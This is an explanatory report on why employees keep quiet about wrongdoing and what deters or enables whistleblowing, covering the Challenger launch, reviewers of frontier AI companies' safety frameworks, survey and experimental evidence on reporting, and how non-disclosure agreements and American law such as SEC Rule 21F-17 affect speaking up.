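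They most often said they had kept quiet for fear that others would see them in a bad light, which would damage relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's note on the research (2015). These answers suggest that employees can keep quiet without expecting anything as drastic as dismissal. But 40 business students are not a representative sample of workers, and the 85 per cent includes anyone who had kept quiet even once in their career. The study's account of people's reasons is more useful than its percentage, but it can't show how well fear or a sense of futility predicts who will report.

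Silence can also mislead the people who keep it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately doubt something, but each takes the others' silence for agreement. This differs from an open secret, in which people know what the others know. For example, when a lecturer asks whether there are any questions, every student may be lost, but nobody raises a hand and each concludes that the rest have understood. The police code of silence may be another case.

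It could also explain part of what happened on the Challenger call. About ten engineers attended Thiokol's private discussion. Boisjoly remembered only himself and Thompson objecting vigorously, and no engineer speaking in favour of launching. Some of the others may have shared his fears and misread one another's silence, though the testimony doesn't establish this. The silence did mislead people further up. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that Reinartz told him the next morning that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. Lucas said he would have objected had he known how many engineers opposed the launch.

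### Why AI staff might hold back from outside reviewers

Many frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, their own rules for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework. Its board, senior managers and staff who see only part of the work may not be able to tell either. This resembles structural secrecy, and they propose having an independent firm check the company's compliance. A reviewer who interviews people from several teams could piece together what each of them knows, and employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told top management.

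This works only if staff are candid, and Homewood and colleagues give several reasons why they might not be. Staff may fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. They may also have a financial reason to stay quiet, because everyone on a team may gain when the company releases a model or its value rises. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which groups with a shared reward acted dishonestly together. An engineer who admits that her team skipped a required test might cost her colleagues a lot of money.

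The law may discourage candour too. If a review shows that a company knew about a possible harm and did nothing, the finding could help prove negligence in court, so an employee might keep quiet to protect her employer. Staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may also worry that talking to a reviewer would breach them, even if the company hired the reviewer.

Homewood and colleagues argue from auditing and studies of other workplaces, without measurements of AI staff, so their case doesn't show how often those staff censor themselves or which of these reasons matters most.

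Their remedies would address some of the reasons better than others. A company can easily tell staff what their confidentiality agreements cover and what they should share with a reviewer. Anonymous surveys and private interviews should reduce the fear of retaliation, though they may not help much when only three people could have known what was reported. Fear of legal liability is harder to remove. If a law firm carries out the review, legal privilege may protect what staff tell it, but could also keep the findings from the public. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance. These might make staff follow the rules more carefully, but they would also give a team that had broken a rule another reason to hide it.

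Candour also doesn't help when staff have stopped noticing a problem. Homewood and colleagues observe that some safety frameworks are vague, and that some companies don't specify how their risk thresholds change. This would make it easy for one exception to become the standard for the next. Homewood and colleagues recommend firmer commitments that state in advance what a company will do if a given condition arises. NASA's launch constraint was similar, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it.

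## When employees report what they have seen

An employee who notices a problem still has several decisions to make before she reports it. Psychologists often describe these decisions using *The Unresponsive Bystander* (1970), in which Bibb Latané and John Darley explained why witnesses to an emergency often fail to help. A witness has to notice what is happening, see that it is serious and feel responsible for acting. At work, an employee will usually also ask whether a report would achieve anything, how it might harm her and whom she should tell. She can give up at any of these points. These decisions don't always come in this order, and someone who is afraid for her job may find it easier to decide that the problem isn't serious.

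### What people predict and what they do

Researchers can seldom watch an employee decide whether to report wrongdoing, so many describe an invented case and ask people what they would do. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples (18,781 people) and analyzed intended and actual reporting separately. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to what people intended than to what they did. One possible reason is that people who state their attitudes and intentions in the same questionnaire try to be consistent.

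The gap can be very large. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) asked 149 students in Amsterdam to help with what looked like a dangerous study. A stern experimenter told each student that he had kept six people in Rome in complete isolation, unable to see or hear anything. He said that all six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had ignored two who asked him to stop. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, and he asked each student to write an enthusiastic message to recruit friends, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the harmful effects. He then left the student alone for seven minutes with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to the university's research committee.

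About 77 per cent of the students wrote the message and reported nothing. Another 14 per cent refused to write it but didn't report the study. The other 14 students (9 per cent) filed a report, and nine of them had also written the message. When the researchers described the same situation to 138 other students, 64.5 per cent said they would report it and fewer than 4 per cent said they would simply obey. They expected 37 per cent of students in general to report it.

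The students had no jobs to lose and could report anonymously, so fear of dismissal can't explain the low rate. Some may have thought a report unnecessary because the experimenter had told them the committee was already deciding whether to approve his study. The experiment can't show how many employees would report a danger at their own workplace, where they would have more time to think and much more at stake.

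*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) points out that scholars often repeat the warning about hypothetical cases and student samples but have hardly tested it since 2005. People's predictions are clearly a poor guide to how many will report. They may still indicate which conditions matter, though they probably overstate how much.

### Noticing a problem and judging it serious

Estimates of how often employees see wrongdoing vary, partly because surveys cover different things. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analysed a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects the American civil service from abuses. Of the 71,970 federal employees invited, 42,020 took part. About 10 per cent of those who answered the question said they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful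 activity at their agency in the previous 12 months.

In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, by contrast, 45 per cent of American workers had observed wrongdoing, according to a summary by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. That survey used a much wider list of misconduct, including abusive behaviour and lying to employees. A survey published in 2024 by the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, covered about 12,000 employees in 16 countries. Roughly a quarter knew of misconduct at their workplace in the previous year.

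All these figures leave out harm that employees have come to see as normal. An engineer at Morton Thiokol in 1984, for example, might well have said he had seen no wrongdoing.

Employees do have one advantage over most outsiders, because they come across evidence in their ordinary work. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, investigated how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed small companies, dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who had exposed the fraud first. Employees had done so in 17 per cent of cases, journalists and industry regulators in 13 per cent each, and auditors in 10 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices financial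 markets, accounted for only 7 per cent.

The true share for employees may be higher, since they may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and regulators. The share also depends on what counts as exposing a fraud. Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the fraud at the energy company Enron. They did not credit Sherron Watkins, whom many people think of as the whistleblower, because the scandal was already emerging when she became known.

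Many employees who see something wrong aren't sure that it is bad enough to report, or that they could prove it. Of the 3,770 federal employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, 1,764 told someone with the power to act on it, such as a supervisor or an inspector. Another 1,312 told nobody, and most of the rest told only friends, relatives or coworkers. Dungan and colleagues compared those who reported with those who told nobody, using fourteen measures at once. Employees who doubted the proof or the seriousness of the problem were less likely to report it. For an employee who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of reporting, one more point of doubt on a four-point scale corresponded to a chance of about 45 per cent.

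When these employees described the most serious problem they had seen, 60 per cent named waste, such as a badly managed programme, and only 4 per cent named a danger to public health or safety.

People also say they would be more likely to report more serious offences. In one of the studies in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked people how likely they would be to report various offences on a seven-point scale. The average answer was about 6.4 for a fatal stabbing and about 4 for the theft of a dollar from a tip jar. Most workplace problems are less clear than a stabbing. The Psychologist, a British magazine, described a 2012 study by Marcia Miceli, Janet Near and colleagues, who advised organisations to teach staff what counts as enough evidence to speak out. This would probably help less with predictions of harm, which are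 harder to prove.

### Responsibility and loyalty

Afterwards, the Amsterdam students who had obeyed tended to hold the experimenter responsible, and one said simply that he had asked for their cooperation. Those who had refused or reported were more likely to say that they would have been to blame, and one mentioned feeling responsible towards the friends who would have received the message. Because the students gave these reasons after they had acted, some may have been excuses.

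Personality tests, including a scale for honesty and humility, didn't distinguish the students who reported from the others. But only 14 students reported, and Bocchiaro and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed a larger sample to detect differences reliably.

An employee's sense of responsibility to the public can conflict with her sense of responsibility to her colleagues. Waytz and colleagues examined this conflict in five online studies. In one, 142 people wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than to be loyal, or the reverse. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative. Those who had argued for justice averaged 4.98 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for those who had argued for loyalty. The essays made the most difference when the culprit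 was a friend or relative and almost none when he was a stranger. When the researchers repeated the study with 151 people, the gap was a little smaller.

They also asked 135 people to recall a time when someone they knew had done something wrong. People who had reported the culprit said fairness had influenced their decision much more than loyalty, rating them 7.98 and 4.72 on a ten-point scale. Those who had kept quiet rated loyalty at 7.55 and fairness at 4.51. Both groups may have remembered their reasons as better than they were, since loyalty, for example, is a more flattering explanation for silence than laziness.

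In the last study, 157 online workers each wrote an essay on fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw shoddy work that had supposedly come from the previous participant. The researchers asked whether that person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. People who had written about fairness were harsher than those who had written about loyalty, by 4.36 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale. This shows that a reminder about fairness can influence a decision a few minutes later. But the workers risked nothing by reporting a stranger for bad typing, so the result doesn't show that a reminder would persuade an employee to accuse her manager.

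The federal survey offers better evidence about real workplaces. Of the fourteen measures, concern for people outside the organisation had the strongest association with actual reporting. For an employee with a 50 per cent chance of reporting, one extra point of this concern on a five-point scale corresponded to a rise to about 57 per cent, while an extra point of loyalty corresponded to a fall to about 47 per cent.

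Some of the questions make these results less convincing. The measure of concern for others includes willingness to defend people's rights even at the risk of ridicule, which someone who has just reported wrongdoing is likely to claim. The loyalty measure includes worry about relations with coworkers, so it may partly reflect fear of being shunned. After Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost, the association with loyalty was too weak to distinguish confidently from chance.

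In a follow-up study, 150 working people described their attitudes before learning that the questions were about whistleblowing. The same two attitudes predicted whether they said they would report. Yet when asked what would matter most to others in their organisation, they put protection from reprisal and fear of reprisal near the top, and concern for others ninth of fourteen. People may underestimate how much conscience matters, although this study measured only intentions.

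Loyalty can also be a reason to report. Research by van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) suggests that an employee may have to choose between loyalties, for instance to her immediate team and to a wider group that includes it. They think reminding people of the wider groups they belong to could make reporting easier. This agrees with Hirschman's view that loyal members may have more reason to speak up. The evidence on personal closeness is mixed. Participants in the online studies were less willing to report people close to them, but Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found, to their surprise, that closeness was associated with a greater intention to report.

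Studies of known whistleblowers also find strong moral motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines past cases to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. The 30 cases were randomly sampled from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. They date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and the most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations. The typical whistleblower was a well-educated employee in his forties at a large organisation.

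At least 87 per cent of these whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Many had other motives as well. At least a third held a grudge, and 27 per cent had some financial incentive.

The lists cover famous people whose disclosures reached someone, and journalists may prefer a sympathetic hero. Whistleblowers also have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, but motives are hard to judge from news reports. More importantly, the sample includes nobody who stayed silent. Some silent colleagues may have been just as troubled, so we can't conclude from the 87 per cent that conscience explains why some people reported and others didn't.

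### Expecting a result

Someone who feels responsible may still think a report would be useless. In at least 40 per cent of the 30 famous cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act. The figure could be as high as 83 per cent, because Beri and Baker couldn't settle the question in 13 cases. They give many of their results as ranges like this, where the lower figure counts only clear cases and the higher one adds every unclear case. All 30 people reported anyway, so the sample doesn't show how many others gave up. When most of a workforce gives up like this, Morrison and Milliken call it organisational silence.

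In the federal survey, employees were slightly more likely to have reported what they saw if they thought their organisation treated staff fairly, or if they understood what watchdog agencies do with a report. For someone with an even chance of reporting, an extra point on either measure corresponded to a rise of three or four percentage points. Neither is a direct measure of whether employees believed a report would work, though both are probably related to that belief.

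Dungan and colleagues found that employees whose agency had taught them about their rights and how to disclose wrongdoing were no more likely to report it, after controlling for the other factors in the analysis. The teaching may still have been useful if it improved employees' understanding of the watchdogs, which the researchers treated as a separate factor.

Power can also affect what people expect. According to The Psychologist, Miceli, Near and their colleagues recommended giving employees a greater sense of leverage, or influence over the organisation. Employees who are hard to replace already have some of this influence.

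Some people may never think of reporting. Most of the 21 Amsterdam students who refused to write the message but didn't report the study seemed to make up their minds in the first room, before they had seen the forms. They then avoided conversation and eye contact with the experimenter. Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest that it may not have occurred to them that they could do anything more. In Hirschman's terms they chose exit, which left the experimenter free to ask somebody else.

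### What reporting costs

Estimates of the share of whistleblowers who suffer retaliation range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths. In the 2011 American survey, 65 per cent of workers who had witnessed wrongdoing reported it, and 22 per cent of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. In the Institute of Business Ethics' 2024 survey, nearly two-thirds of those who knew of misconduct raised it, and close to half of those who did said they had suffered for it. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of the famous cases they studied.

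The highest figure comes from corporate fraud. Where journalists named the employee who exposed a fraud, that person claimed in 82 per cent of cases to have been fired, forced out or given significantly different work. Many of these employees told reporters they wouldn't do it again. But Dyck and colleagues found employee whistleblowers in fewer than 40 cases, and just under half weren't individually identified, so the 82 per cent is based on only about 20 cases.

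These estimates differ largely because they cover different kinds of reports. Most reports in a general survey are probably complaints to a manager about ordinary misconduct. Senior executives have much more reason to retaliate against an employee who exposes a large fraud, because the exposure may send them to prison or ruin the company. Surveys of employed people also tend to miss those who lost a job and didn't find another. None of the estimates compares people who reported with similar colleagues who didn't, so some may include demotions that would have happened anyway.

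Among 30 famous whistleblowers, retaliation most often took the form of harassment (27 to 37 per cent) or unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). Four received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Reporting damaged the careers of about half, but between 17 and 30 per cent ended up better off. Erin Brockovich, for example, received $2.5 million after exposing pollution by the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric, though she had never worked there.

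Whistleblowers can also suffer from stress and hostility from colleagues. In a 2010 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, which Beri and Baker cite, 13 of 26 people who had exposed wrongdoing by drug companies reported stress-related health problems, such as insomnia and panic attacks. A review by Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describes research in which people who had behaved questionably often disparaged those who spoke out against that behaviour. Social pressure was a deterrent in at least 47 per cent of the famous cases, and fear of retaliation was clearly a deterrent in 43 per cent.

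It is harder to tell how many people retaliation deters from reporting. In 2011, 46 per cent of American workers who had witnessed wrongdoing and kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Federal employees who feared reprisals said they would be less likely to report wrongdoing in future, but this fear did not predict whether they had reported what they had already seen.

One explanation is that people exaggerate the importance of fear when they imagine reporting or excuse their silence. Another is that the board measured fear after employees had decided whether to report. An employee who reported fearlessly and then lost a promotion would now be afraid, while a frightened colleague who kept quiet would have faced no reprisal. That timing would hide even a large deterrent effect. The same survey found that employees who cared most about confidentiality and protection from reprisal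 were less likely to have reported, which suggests that the risks of reporting do matter.

Managers can influence the risks of reporting. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that features of the situation may be the best predictors of retaliation. The management scholar Amy Edmondson has studied a milder version of the same problem through psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors.

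In a study of eight hospital units, Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer recorded medication errors. They had more, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. An organisation with few reports may therefore have few problems, or it may have staff who are afraid to report them. But eight units is a small sample, and a nurse who admits to giving the wrong dose takes a different risk from an accountant who accuses the finance director of fraud. Psychological safety probably helps most with the early, informal complaints that may make whistleblowing unnecessary.

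### Inside first, then outside

Most employees who report wrongdoing start inside their own organisation. Of the 1,764 federal employees in the survey who reported wrongdoing, about 95 per cent told a supervisor, a more senior official or their agency's internal watchdog, the inspector general. Only 359 told someone outside the agency, such as a union representative, a member of Congress or a journalist, and 272 of those also reported internally. The survey didn't establish which they did first.

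Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or whose agency had taught them how to report, were slightly more likely to use only internal channels. About 80 per cent of those who reported used only these channels, and each extra point on the scale for either factor corresponded to a rise of roughly two percentage points. Moral concerns did not predict the choice of channel. Dungan and colleagues found no sign that people who reported externally cared less about others or more about their own bonuses, although they note that some scholars regard external whistleblowing as antisocial.

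In the famous cases, by contrast, half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent made their last report outside. Beri and Baker note that a 2019 study of British whistleblowers by Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips found the same shift towards independent, external recipients. This fits Near and Miceli's account of whistleblowing as a process that can repeat, and retaliation along the way may convince someone that nobody inside will help.

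The much higher starting figure probably results from how people become famous. If a manager quietly fixes a fault after a complaint, no journalist writes about it, so lists of notable cases leave out most of the internal reports that worked. These lists are better evidence that people report outside the organization after an internal report fails than of how often internal reports fail.

Only four of the 30 famous whistleblowers (13 per cent) sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it. The 13 per cent figure is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general, because people who remain anonymous seldom become famous. In the corporate frauds, 45 per cent of employee whistleblowers did not identify themselves individually. Some whistleblowers do have reasons to use their names, since an employer can't easily punish them unnoticed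 once the public knows who they are.

In the famous cases, at least two-thirds of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. The wrongdoing itself often lasted much longer, with a median of about three years among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing whose end date Beri and Baker could find. This figure includes time before anyone discovered the problem, so it doesn't measure how slowly organisations responded.

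### Where the methods agree

Fairly consistent evidence, from surveys of people who saw wrongdoing and experiments with invented offences, suggests that people are more likely to report a problem when they are confident it is real and serious. The conflict between concern for outsiders and loyalty to colleagues also appears in experiments, in people's memories and in the federal survey. But Waytz, Dungan and Young did all of that research, so the finding would be more convincing if other researchers replicated it in a workplace.

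There is less evidence that people report when they expect a result. Many famous whistleblowers doubted that reporting would bring one but reported anyway, and the federal survey measured this expectation only indirectly.

Fear of retaliation is the hardest condition to assess. People often mention it when they talk about themselves, but it is not prominent in the best available data on what they did. Employees who were too afraid to report never appear in lists of whistleblowers, and surveys usually reach everyone else after the event. To find out how much fear matters, researchers would need to ask employees about their fears first and then follow them for several years, including those who leave.

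## Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements

Confidentiality contracts add the risk of a lawsuit to the other risks of speaking up. They also protect information that employers have good reason to keep private, so abolishing them outright would also do harm.

### What confidentiality protects

Companies usually use NDAs to protect trade secrets. A company has less reason to spend years developing a manufacturing process if any employee can take it to a competitor, and LawAI makes the same point about research at AI developers. Companies also hold personal data about people who never agreed to make it public. Employees working on a chatbot may be able to read users' conversations about their illnesses or marriages. Security details need protection too, since a list of unrepaired flaws in a company's systems would help an attacker break in.

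At an AI developer, the most sensitive secret is often the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on rented computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to get the copy back. Some test results are also risky to disclose. A document warning that a model can help someone make a pathogen may also include the exact requests that produced the help, which are closer to instructions than to a warning.

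If a law let staff disclose anything about a frontier model, the developer would have no legal remedy against an engineer who published the weights, even if a foreign intelligence service had paid him. The developer would probably respond by letting fewer people see sensitive work. That would worsen structural secrecy, because fewer employees would know enough to recognise a danger.

These arguments support secrecy for particular kinds of information, but they don't justify a promise never to criticise an employer or a ban on confidential reports to a regulator. In a law review note, Lanza (2026) points out that other areas of law already protect much of the information at issue. An NDA can still cover information that those laws don't. For instance, instructions for misusing a model would not be a trade secret if they had no commercial value.

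There is some evidence that firms can protect their secrets without non-compete agreements, which forbid workers to join a competitor for a time. *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, reports an experiment in which two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Every contract included an NDA, and some, chosen at random, also included a non-compete. Removing the non-compete increased movement between competing employers by 36 to 52 per cent, but the researchers found no sign that it led to more leaks. The experiment doesn't show what would happen without the NDA, and a recruiter on a short contract probably knows fewer secrets worth stealing than an AI researcher does.

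### How the terms silence lawful speech

Many NDAs cover far more than secrets of this kind. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes a contract from the Weinstein Company, a film producer, that barred an employee from disclosing any non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company or its executives. Read literally, this covers both a film's budget and a sexual assault by an executive. The paper also quotes a non-disparagement agreement in which the employee promises, with no time limit, not to make any written or oral statement that disparages the company's reputation.

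An employer with nothing to hide may still use broad confidentiality language. LawAI suggests that some companies do so out of caution. A company's lawyer is more likely to be blamed for a clause that covers too little than for one that covers too much. The employee has to guess whether "confidential information" includes her worries about a product, and a cautious person will assume that it does.

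Employees often sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join a company, before they know anything worth disclosing. They can't tell whether they are agreeing to keep quiet about a recipe or a hazard, so they can't sensibly decide what their silence is worth. They could refuse the job, but few people do so over a page of hiring paperwork.

NDAs often require employees to keep the agreement's existence confidential, according to Fortune (2024). An employee who has signed one can't safely ask a colleague whether he signed a similar agreement, or whether he thinks it covers a fault they have both noticed. Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*, criticize companies for using these contracts to stop workers from sharing critical information with one another as well as with the public. Workers who can't share information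 with one another lose what O'Donnell calls horizontal voice.

Employers can pay people to sign these agreements. A departing employee may get a few months' salary only if she signs, and someone who settles a legal claim may get much more. OpenAI's exit terms went further and put at risk equity that staff had already earned. An employee who has just lost her job may badly need the money, and if the contract lets the company reclaim it, she could still lose it by speaking out years later.

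Companies rarely have to go to court to enforce these agreements. Sockin and colleagues cite an employment lawyer who advises companies to send former staff who post bad reviews online a strong letter with a copy of the agreement, because they may then take the review down. Bullock and Arnold note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that even a lawsuit that would fail can discourage a whistleblower. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so an employee can win and still lose a great deal of money.

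Some people silence themselves without receiving a legal threat. Pariss Athena, a Black woman who had interned at a large technology company, described her experiences of racism there on a podcast. Almost as soon as it came out, she remembered her NDA and, fearing legal action, asked the host to take the episode down.

### Evidence from unenforceable non-competes

Researchers cannot easily study directly whether a contract can silence people when no court would enforce it. The best evidence is about non-competes, which some American states, notably California, refuse to enforce against almost any employee, so it applies to NDAs only by analogy.

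Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 Americans who were working or looking for work. People with non-competes tended to change jobs less and, when they did move, to avoid competitors, whether or not their state enforced non-competes. Even in states that didn't, employees frequently gave the contract as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

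*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), an earlier version of the research, reports that employees who believed their employer would sue and a court would enforce the contract were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of their non-compete. A reminder from the employer was associated with a 39-point increase, and the association with beliefs fell sharply once the analysis accounted for reminders. State law had no relation to whether employees saw their non-compete as a barrier.

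The survey can't prove that reminders caused people to stay, because employers may remind mainly the employees they most expect to leave for a competitor. About two-thirds of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision to move, so the contracts deter some workers much more than others.

Many workers don't know the law. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think non-competes, including their own, are enforceable even when they clearly aren't. According to a review of the article on the legal website Jotwell, about 75 per cent of employees in states that enforce non-competes believed they were enforceable, as did about 70 per cent in states that don't enforce them. People apparently assume that a signed contract is binding wherever they live. In the experiment with freelance recruiters,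 many seemed unaware that they had a non-compete until the firms contacted them after the job had ended.

An employee who wrongly believes that a non-compete is enforceable is likely to make the same mistake about an NDA, which may be in the same bundle of documents. But courts are more willing to enforce NDAs, so fear of one is more often justified. An employer can also easily discover that a former employee has joined a competitor, but may never identify someone who tips off a regulator. An employee who refuses a job usually gives something up, while one who keeps quiet about a danger to strangers may lose nothing, so a weaker threat might be enough to silence her. Because of these differences, the non-compete research can't be used to estimate how many whistleblowers NDAs deter, though it does show that an unenforceable term can change behaviour.

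### How common NDAs are

The most detailed estimate, from *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021), is that 57 per cent of American workers have an NDA and 88 per cent of firms use them for at least some staff. The paper uses data on about 33,000 workers and 1,800 firms, but the workers were visitors to Payscale, a website that estimates what people should earn, and may not be typical. Fortune cites estimates from various researchers of 33 to 57 per cent, which also cover similar restrictions. In research by Penn State University and Lift Our Voices, a group that campaigns against such contracts, about 45 per cent of workers reported having an NDA, according to HR Dive. Roughly half of American workers is a reasonable estimate.

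All these figures depend on workers knowing what they signed. They also make no distinction between an NDA that protects only a recipe and one that covers everything an employee sees at work.

In the Payscale data, NDAs were least common in construction (41 per cent) and most common in professional, scientific and technical services (70 per cent). The share is probably above 70 per cent at frontier AI developers, because almost everyone there works near valuable secrets.

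### When three states narrowed NDAs

Industries that use more NDAs also get better reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously. The NDAs might keep employees from posting complaints. Or they might help companies protect their secrets, earn more and treat staff better. It's also possible that well-run industries happen to use more NDAs.

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr used changes in state law to separate these explanations. After the #MeToo movement drew attention to contracts that concealed sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws against using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. Employers could still use NDAs to protect trade secrets. California's law covered all unlawful acts in the workplace and applied even to existing contracts. New Jersey's covered only discrimination,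 retaliation and harassment, and only in new contracts.

The researchers analysed about 3.7 million Glassdoor reviews from January 2015 to June 2021. The legislatures that passed these laws had also passed other measures that could have affected ratings, such as new rules on harassment training. To separate the effects, the researchers compared industries where NDAs were common with industries where they were rare, assuming that the other measures affected both alike. They also checked whether the gap had changed in the same way in states without such a law, in case the industries with many NDAs were getting worse everywhere. If NDAs had been hiding bad news, ratings should have fallen most in those industries, and only in the three states with the laws.

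Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the results of the paper's final version, published the same year. The average rating fell by about 6 per cent, mainly at firms that already had low ratings. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent, and reviewers offered management more advice.

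The 2022 draft has slightly different figures but shows the scale of the changes more clearly. The average rating fell by about 0.16 of a star on a five-star scale. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from an average of about 14 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of reviews mentioned harassment, so even a rise of nearly a quarter in that share adds less than half a percentage point.

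Reviewers who gave three stars or fewer also became about a fifth less likely to hide their job titles. People who write harsh reviews usually have more reason to hide, so the change suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. The change also makes it less likely that ratings fell because workplaces had suddenly become worse.

The results closest to whistleblowing are weaker. Sexual harassment charges to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, rose by about 26 per cent after the laws changed. But the researchers had no industry breakdown, so they could only compare states, and charges by women had begun to rise before the laws took effect. The estimated 43 per cent rise in complaint-driven safety inspections was too imprecise to distinguish from chance, and the coronavirus pandemic gave workers many new reasons to complain about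 safety in the same period.

The study covers millions of reviews, but its main comparison depends on three states and fifteen industries. The pandemic may also have affected high-NDA industries differently in California than elsewhere, and the method can't fully remove that effect. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and when the researchers adjusted for it, the fall in ratings was a fifth smaller. On the other hand, Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, so the study may understate how much NDAs suppress speech under a person's own name.

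A small interview study by Mark Gough, a professor of labour relations at Penn State, described in Legal Dive, gives reason to doubt the effect of New Jersey's law on NDAs. Only one of the eight people he interviewed on the employees' side of misconduct claims had known about the law before coming forward. Most of the employers and personnel managers hadn't heard of it either, and one lawyer called it "a nothingburger". Some lawyers had started to recommend non-disparagement agreements instead of NDAs. One admitted that such a clause might not hold up in court but thought very few people would risk their settlement to find out.

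The two studies can both be right. New Jersey's law was the narrowest of the three, and publicity may have made people elsewhere less nervous even if they couldn't name a specific law. But a new law won't reassure everyone. *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) points out that workers might still think they need to hire a lawyer before they speak, or might expect informal retaliation.

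If employees speak more freely, managers may have more reason to fix problems. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. Such limits may also have drawbacks. In *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found that after similar laws passed, startups promoted more women but hired fewer and raised less venture capital. They think the firms saw a greater legal risk.

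### Limits in American law

The oldest limit on these agreements is the public policy doctrine, under which a court may refuse to enforce a promise if enforcing it would harm the public too much. In 1996, a federal appeals court stopped the drug company Astra USA from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from talking to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. But courts weigh each case separately. In 2011, another appeals court enforced a confidentiality agreement against Mary Cafasso, who had copied tens of thousands of pages from the defence contractor General Dynamics while preparing a fraud claim. The court ruled against her largely because so much of what she took had nothing to do with the alleged fraud.

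Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is clearer. Since 2011 it has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The SEC can also punish a company for the wording of a contract alone. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto lists two early cases:

- KBR, an engineering contractor, paid $130,000 in April 2015. It had told witnesses in some internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of nobody whom this had actually stopped.
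- NeuStar, a technology company, paid $180,000 in December 2016. Its severance agreements forbade former staff to disparage it to regulators, and those who did could lose nearly all their severance pay. At least 246 people had signed, and the SEC found that the clause had deterred at least one of them.

Companies of this size could easily afford such penalties. Some later penalties were much larger, such as the $10 million that the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid in 2023. The rule applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones, and former OpenAI staff relied on it in their 2024 complaint to the SEC. But it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would cover an employee who thinks her company lied to investors about a dangerous product, but probably not one who thinks only that the product is dangerous.

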